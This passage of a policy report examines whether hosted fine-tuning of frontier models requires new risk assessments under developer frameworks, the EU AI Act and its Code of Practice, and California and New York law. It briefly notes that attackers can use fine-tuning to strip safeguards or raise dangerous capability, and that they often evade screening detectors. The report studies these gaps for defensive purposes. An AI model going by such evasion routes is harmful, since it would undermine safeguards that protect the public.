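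A developer could reply that dangerous capability matters only if someone can use it, and that a host controls both the training and the use of the model. This reply relies on the developer's safeguards rather than on its tuned models being below the threshold. The developer therefore has to treat those models as possibly above it and show that its safeguards are strong enough for a High-capability model. A check that misses 44% of harmful jobs would be only a small part of the evidence for that.

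The developer would also need to measure its own detection rate. It could do so by having staff pose as customers and submit harmful jobs, which would also show which checks miss the same jobs. Without such trials, the developer could count the jobs it had stopped but would have little idea what proportion of harmful jobs that was.

Screening could be more useful for assessing capability if providers also used it to sort jobs by subject. A system can recognise that a file is about chemistry without classifying it as harmful. The provider could let the job run and then test the tuned model's knowledge of chemistry and biology before releasing it to the customer. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs were in sensitive fields (another illustrative number), the provider would run 200 capability tests instead of 10,000. Most of those customers would notice only a delay.

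WMDP would be quick to run as a first test, although it measures knowledge of dangerous subjects, not the ability to help someone in a laboratory. A large rise in the score could lead to a fuller assessment. A small rise would be some reassurance about that customer's model, but would not show what a better-prepared customer could achieve.

### What developers have said about its weight

The developers' public statements are mostly general. When OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning, it did not report how many harmful jobs its safeguards caught or whether those safeguards had influenced its decision to offer the service. In its later guide, OpenAI lists the 13 categories but not the pass thresholds.

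Microsoft says that its checks "help detect and prevent harmful content" and gives no detection rate. This is a modest claim that fits what the checks do. Amazon is similarly cautious, saying that its abuse detection is meant to help prevent misuse.

Anthropic made the boldest claim of the four companies in July 2024, when customers became able to tune Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's cloud. It wrote that its fine-tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". This claim is about the tuned models themselves, and test results from before and after tuning would have let readers check it. The announcement gives such results for accuracy in moderating comments, but not for harmful outputs.

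Egler and colleagues call their agent the best detector of its kind, but write that attackers could still often evade it and that it needs more work before a provider could rely on it in production.

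## European and Californian law on modified models

Developers wrote most of the rules and checks described so far and can change them. The European Union and California have also passed laws on the most capable models, including rules for models that change after release. Neither law specifically requires a new assessment when a company opens a fine-tuning service, but the EU's rules come closer.

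### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. A provider is a company or person that develops such a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Providers can be based anywhere in the world.

The Act sets stricter duties for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations). The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can also classify other models as having systemic risk. Providers have to test these models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

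The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out how a company can meet the stricter duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies. Before putting a model on the market, signatories write a Model Report that explains why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

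### When a Model Report needs an update

Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions under which the company said its justification would stop holding has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what its set-up allows it to do) have changed or will change materially, for instance through further post-training or access to more tools.
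- The way people use the model or build it into other systems has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments, such as better testing methods, suggest that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

An update requires a full risk assessment, though the company can reuse any earlier parts that are still appropriate.

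Opening a fine-tuning service could provide several of these grounds, because customers will do further post-training and use the model in new ways. The code's glossary counts versions "fine-tuned for different purposes" as versions of the same model, so it would be hard for a company to argue that its report describes only the base model. Signatories must consider all the versions that together create a risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few safeguards. A customer's version that is better at chemistry and refuses less often could fall into both categories.

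Even so, the company must update its report only if the service materially undermines its justification. A developer that had fine-tuned the model thoroughly in its original tests, and found it well below any dangerous level, could reasonably leave its report unchanged. The company in the earlier example, whose model narrowly missed the threshold without any training in biology, would find that decision harder to defend.

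The deadline is less clear. Normally, a company has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish an update after learning that it needs one. If the update is needed because the company is deliberately changing a model it is putting on the market, it must finish the assessment before release. A company could argue that a fine-tuning service changes who can alter the model but not the model itself, and that the assessment can therefore wait until after launch. But signatories also agree to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce risk. Starting the assessment after customers had begun training would serve that purpose badly.

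Signatories also commit to running lighter tests at trigger points they choose, and the code suggests user access as one basis for choosing them. Opening a fine-tuning service would be a natural trigger point.

For its most capable models, a signatory to the code must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI's version of this exception mentions only material changes in capability, so OpenAI could skip an update that the code requires when fine-tuning access has changed a model's affordances.

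### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The code has lighter rules for a model that resembles one whose risks a company has already found acceptable. The company doesn't have to use outside evaluators for such a model or publish a summary of its report. If the model meets the test for every systemic risk the company has identified, the six-monthly updates aren't required either.

The older model must be a "safe reference model", which means that either the company has completed a full assessment and sent the report to the AI Office, or the model was on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the model and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI released o4-mini in April 2025, so it could qualify without a full assessment under the code.

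The newer model then has to meet three requirements:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on relevant light benchmarks are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no other difference, including in safeguards or propensities, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

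A host could try to use this test for its customers' tuned models, with the base model as the reference. A model tuned to write in a company's house style would probably pass, while the one that exceeded the threshold on laboratory troubleshooting probably would not. The host would have to run capability benchmarks on a tuned model to find out, which goes beyond the content checks that OpenAI and Microsoft describe.

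### Fine-tuning in the required tests

The code is stricter on fine-tuning than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which does not mention hosted fine-tuning in its rules for testers. Signatories must use state-of-the-art elicitation, and Samwald and colleagues list fine-tuning among the methods. Testers must also match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model. If those people could buy fine-tuning from the provider, a prompt-only test would not meet this requirement.

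Safeguards must withstand attacks, including "fine-tuning attacks", given how the company distributes the model. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify its decision, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. A developer that relied on data screening to justify offering a fine-tuning service would therefore have to test the screening thoroughly.

### When a customer becomes the provider

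Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

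Suppose the original model took 10²⁵ operations to train and a customer's tuning run takes 10²¹:

10²¹ ÷ 10²⁵ = 0.0001 = 0.01%

A third of the original training compute is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the customer's run would have to be more than 3,300 times larger to pass the test. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the model's size, so a customer would need about a third as much data as the developer used to train the original model, which is far more than any ordinary customer uses.

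Few customers know how much compute was used to train a closed model. If they can't estimate it, the threshold for their modification is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for any other. A customer who exceeded the threshold with a systemic-risk model would have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the model's risks. For other models, the customer's documentation need only cover the modification.

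In its guidelines, the European Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, which leaves room to treat a smaller run as significant if it changed the model enough. The Commission is less flexible in its *General FAQ*, where it writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the law's meaning.

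The Commission said it might change its approach as technology develops. Its priorities for 2026 included a review of compute thresholds, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That review may not affect the one-third test, which is in guidelines rather than legislation. The law firm Mayer Brown's July update, *EU AI Act News* (2026), reports no change to the test.

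### Who modifies a hosted model

The one-third test applies only to outside companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's analysis, notes that a provider's own later training never legally creates a new model, however extensive it is. The provider must keep assessing the same model's risks throughout its life.

Who counts as making the change in hosted fine-tuning therefore matters. The European Commission writes in a footnote that this depends on the case, and that control of the weights may be an important factor when customers fine-tune through an API. When OpenAI trains a tuned model on its own servers and keeps the weights, the footnote is a good reason to treat the result as another version of OpenAI's model. But the customer chose the data and the purpose, so it is also possible to treat the customer as having made the change.

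Microsoft's service is harder to classify because Microsoft runs the training on OpenAI's models, so the company controlling the weights may be neither the original provider nor the customer. If Microsoft counts as an outside modifier, each tuning job would fall far below the one-third compute threshold, so Microsoft would not become the provider of the tuned model. OpenAI would still have to assess its own model's risks, but it might know little about Microsoft's customers.

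### Compute as a measure of changed risk

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, but a company can estimate compute before training begins and without running specialist tests. A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike, since training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute.

The weakness of the one-third threshold is that small fine-tuning runs can change a model substantially. Makora's kernel training and the insecure-code experiment used so little data that both would almost certainly have fallen far below it.

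Training gpt-oss-120b cost an estimated $4.2 million, as noted earlier, so a third of the training compute would cost about $1.4 million. In its tests of gpt-oss, OpenAI assumed that an attacker would spend at least $1 million on fine-tuning. An attacker who spent that minimum would not count as a provider, even though OpenAI considered such an attacker serious enough to plan for.

The compute test makes more sense as a way to divide responsibility than as a measure of danger. The Commission reasons that an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change systemic risk. This implies that the original provider is more often responsible for foreseeing the effects of smaller modifications. A customer whose fine-tuning run used 0.01% of the original training compute would not take on a provider's duties, but the developer should still have considered what such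 a run could do.

### California's transparency law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. That threshold is ten times the EU's, so the model in the calculation above would fall outside the California law.

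A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic information, such as the model's intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

California's Act does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model qualifies, so one company could count fine-tuning access as a substantial modification while another does not. Large developers must also follow the framework they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company promised in its framework to reassess a model before opening it to fine-tuning, that promise would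 be legally enforceable.

A drug company that tunes a frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it has itself used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The model's original developer might be deploying a substantially modified model when it gives the drug company access to the tuned version. But on that reading, the developer could have to publish a report on every private model that a customer had changed substantially, which lawmakers probably did not intend. Opening a fine-tuning service is even harder to describe as deploying a substantially modified model, because the base model has not changed.

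New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law, including the requirement to report on new and substantially modified models. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

### Who answers for a harmful tuned model

For models that are large enough to fall under these laws, responsibility divides roughly as follows.

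| Situation | Developer of the base model | Customer who tunes it |
|---|---|---|
| EU, training on the developer's servers | Must keep assessing the model, probably including tuned versions | Normally has no duties as a model provider |
| EU, training on another company's servers | Must assess its own model, including foreseeable changes | Normally has none; the host's position is unclear |
| EU, training on downloaded weights | Must take fine-tuning into account when assessing the model | Becomes a provider if the change is significant, with a third of the original compute as the usual test |
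| California | Must report on new and substantially modified models and, if large, follow its framework | Has none unless it is a frontier developer itself |
| New York, from January 2027 | Will have similar duties to those in California | Will have none unless it is a frontier developer itself |

These duties concern assessment and reporting. If a tuned model caused harm, a court would have to apply other laws to decide whether the developer, the host or the customer should compensate the victims. The Commission's guidelines exclude liability law, and only the attorney general can seek penalties under California's reporting rules.

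A customer can also have duties under the AI Act because of how it uses a model. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system whether or not it trains the model. The rules for such uses apply from December 2027. They would not cover the drug company merely because its model had become better at planning syntheses.

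The clearest gap is between what the customer knows and what the developer knows. The customer may discover that its tuned model has become much more skilled, but the developer has the tests and expertise to judge whether that is dangerous. CERRE finds no direct duty in the AI Act for someone who modifies an AI system to notify its original provider, and notes that providers may see little of how customers use a system through an API. When the developer hosts the fine-tuning, it can at least test the tuned model, but if the customer downloads the weights, the developer may never learn of the gain.

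### Proposals for judging changes

CERRE recommends that the AI Office issue guidance on which changes to high-risk AI systems count as substantial. It suggests looking at new functions and significant changes in behaviour, and lists fine-tuning on different data and altered safeguards among the changes that could raise risk. A similar approach to general-purpose models would fit the evidence on fine-tuning better than a test based on compute alone, because it would look at what had changed in the model.

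CERRE also suggests that regulators consider a periodic review of whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one. Such a review would suit hosted fine-tuning, where customers can further tune a model they have already tuned. A host could compare the latest version with the original base model rather than with the version just before it.

There is a good case against making such rules too broad. CERRE warns that companies might avoid improving their systems if routine updates forced them to repeat compliance work, and acknowledges that periodic reviews would add to the burden. A small customer might also be unable to tell whether its model had become dangerous. These concerns favour giving the testing duty to the host and limiting it to fine-tuning jobs in sensitive fields. CERRE's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning,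 but CERRE's warning about repeated compliance work is still reasonable.

### What applies in December 2026

The EU AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models, require safeguards or a recall, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 changes to the Act, which Mayer Brown summarises, delayed the rules for high-risk systems but not these powers.

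No enforcement action over a fine-tuning service is publicly known in Europe or California, so regulators and courts have not settled whether launching such a service requires a new report, or who counts as modifying a hosted model.

Providers of models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the European Commission applies that deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. GPT-4o is one of these models, but most customers will lose their fine-tuned versions of it before the deadline.
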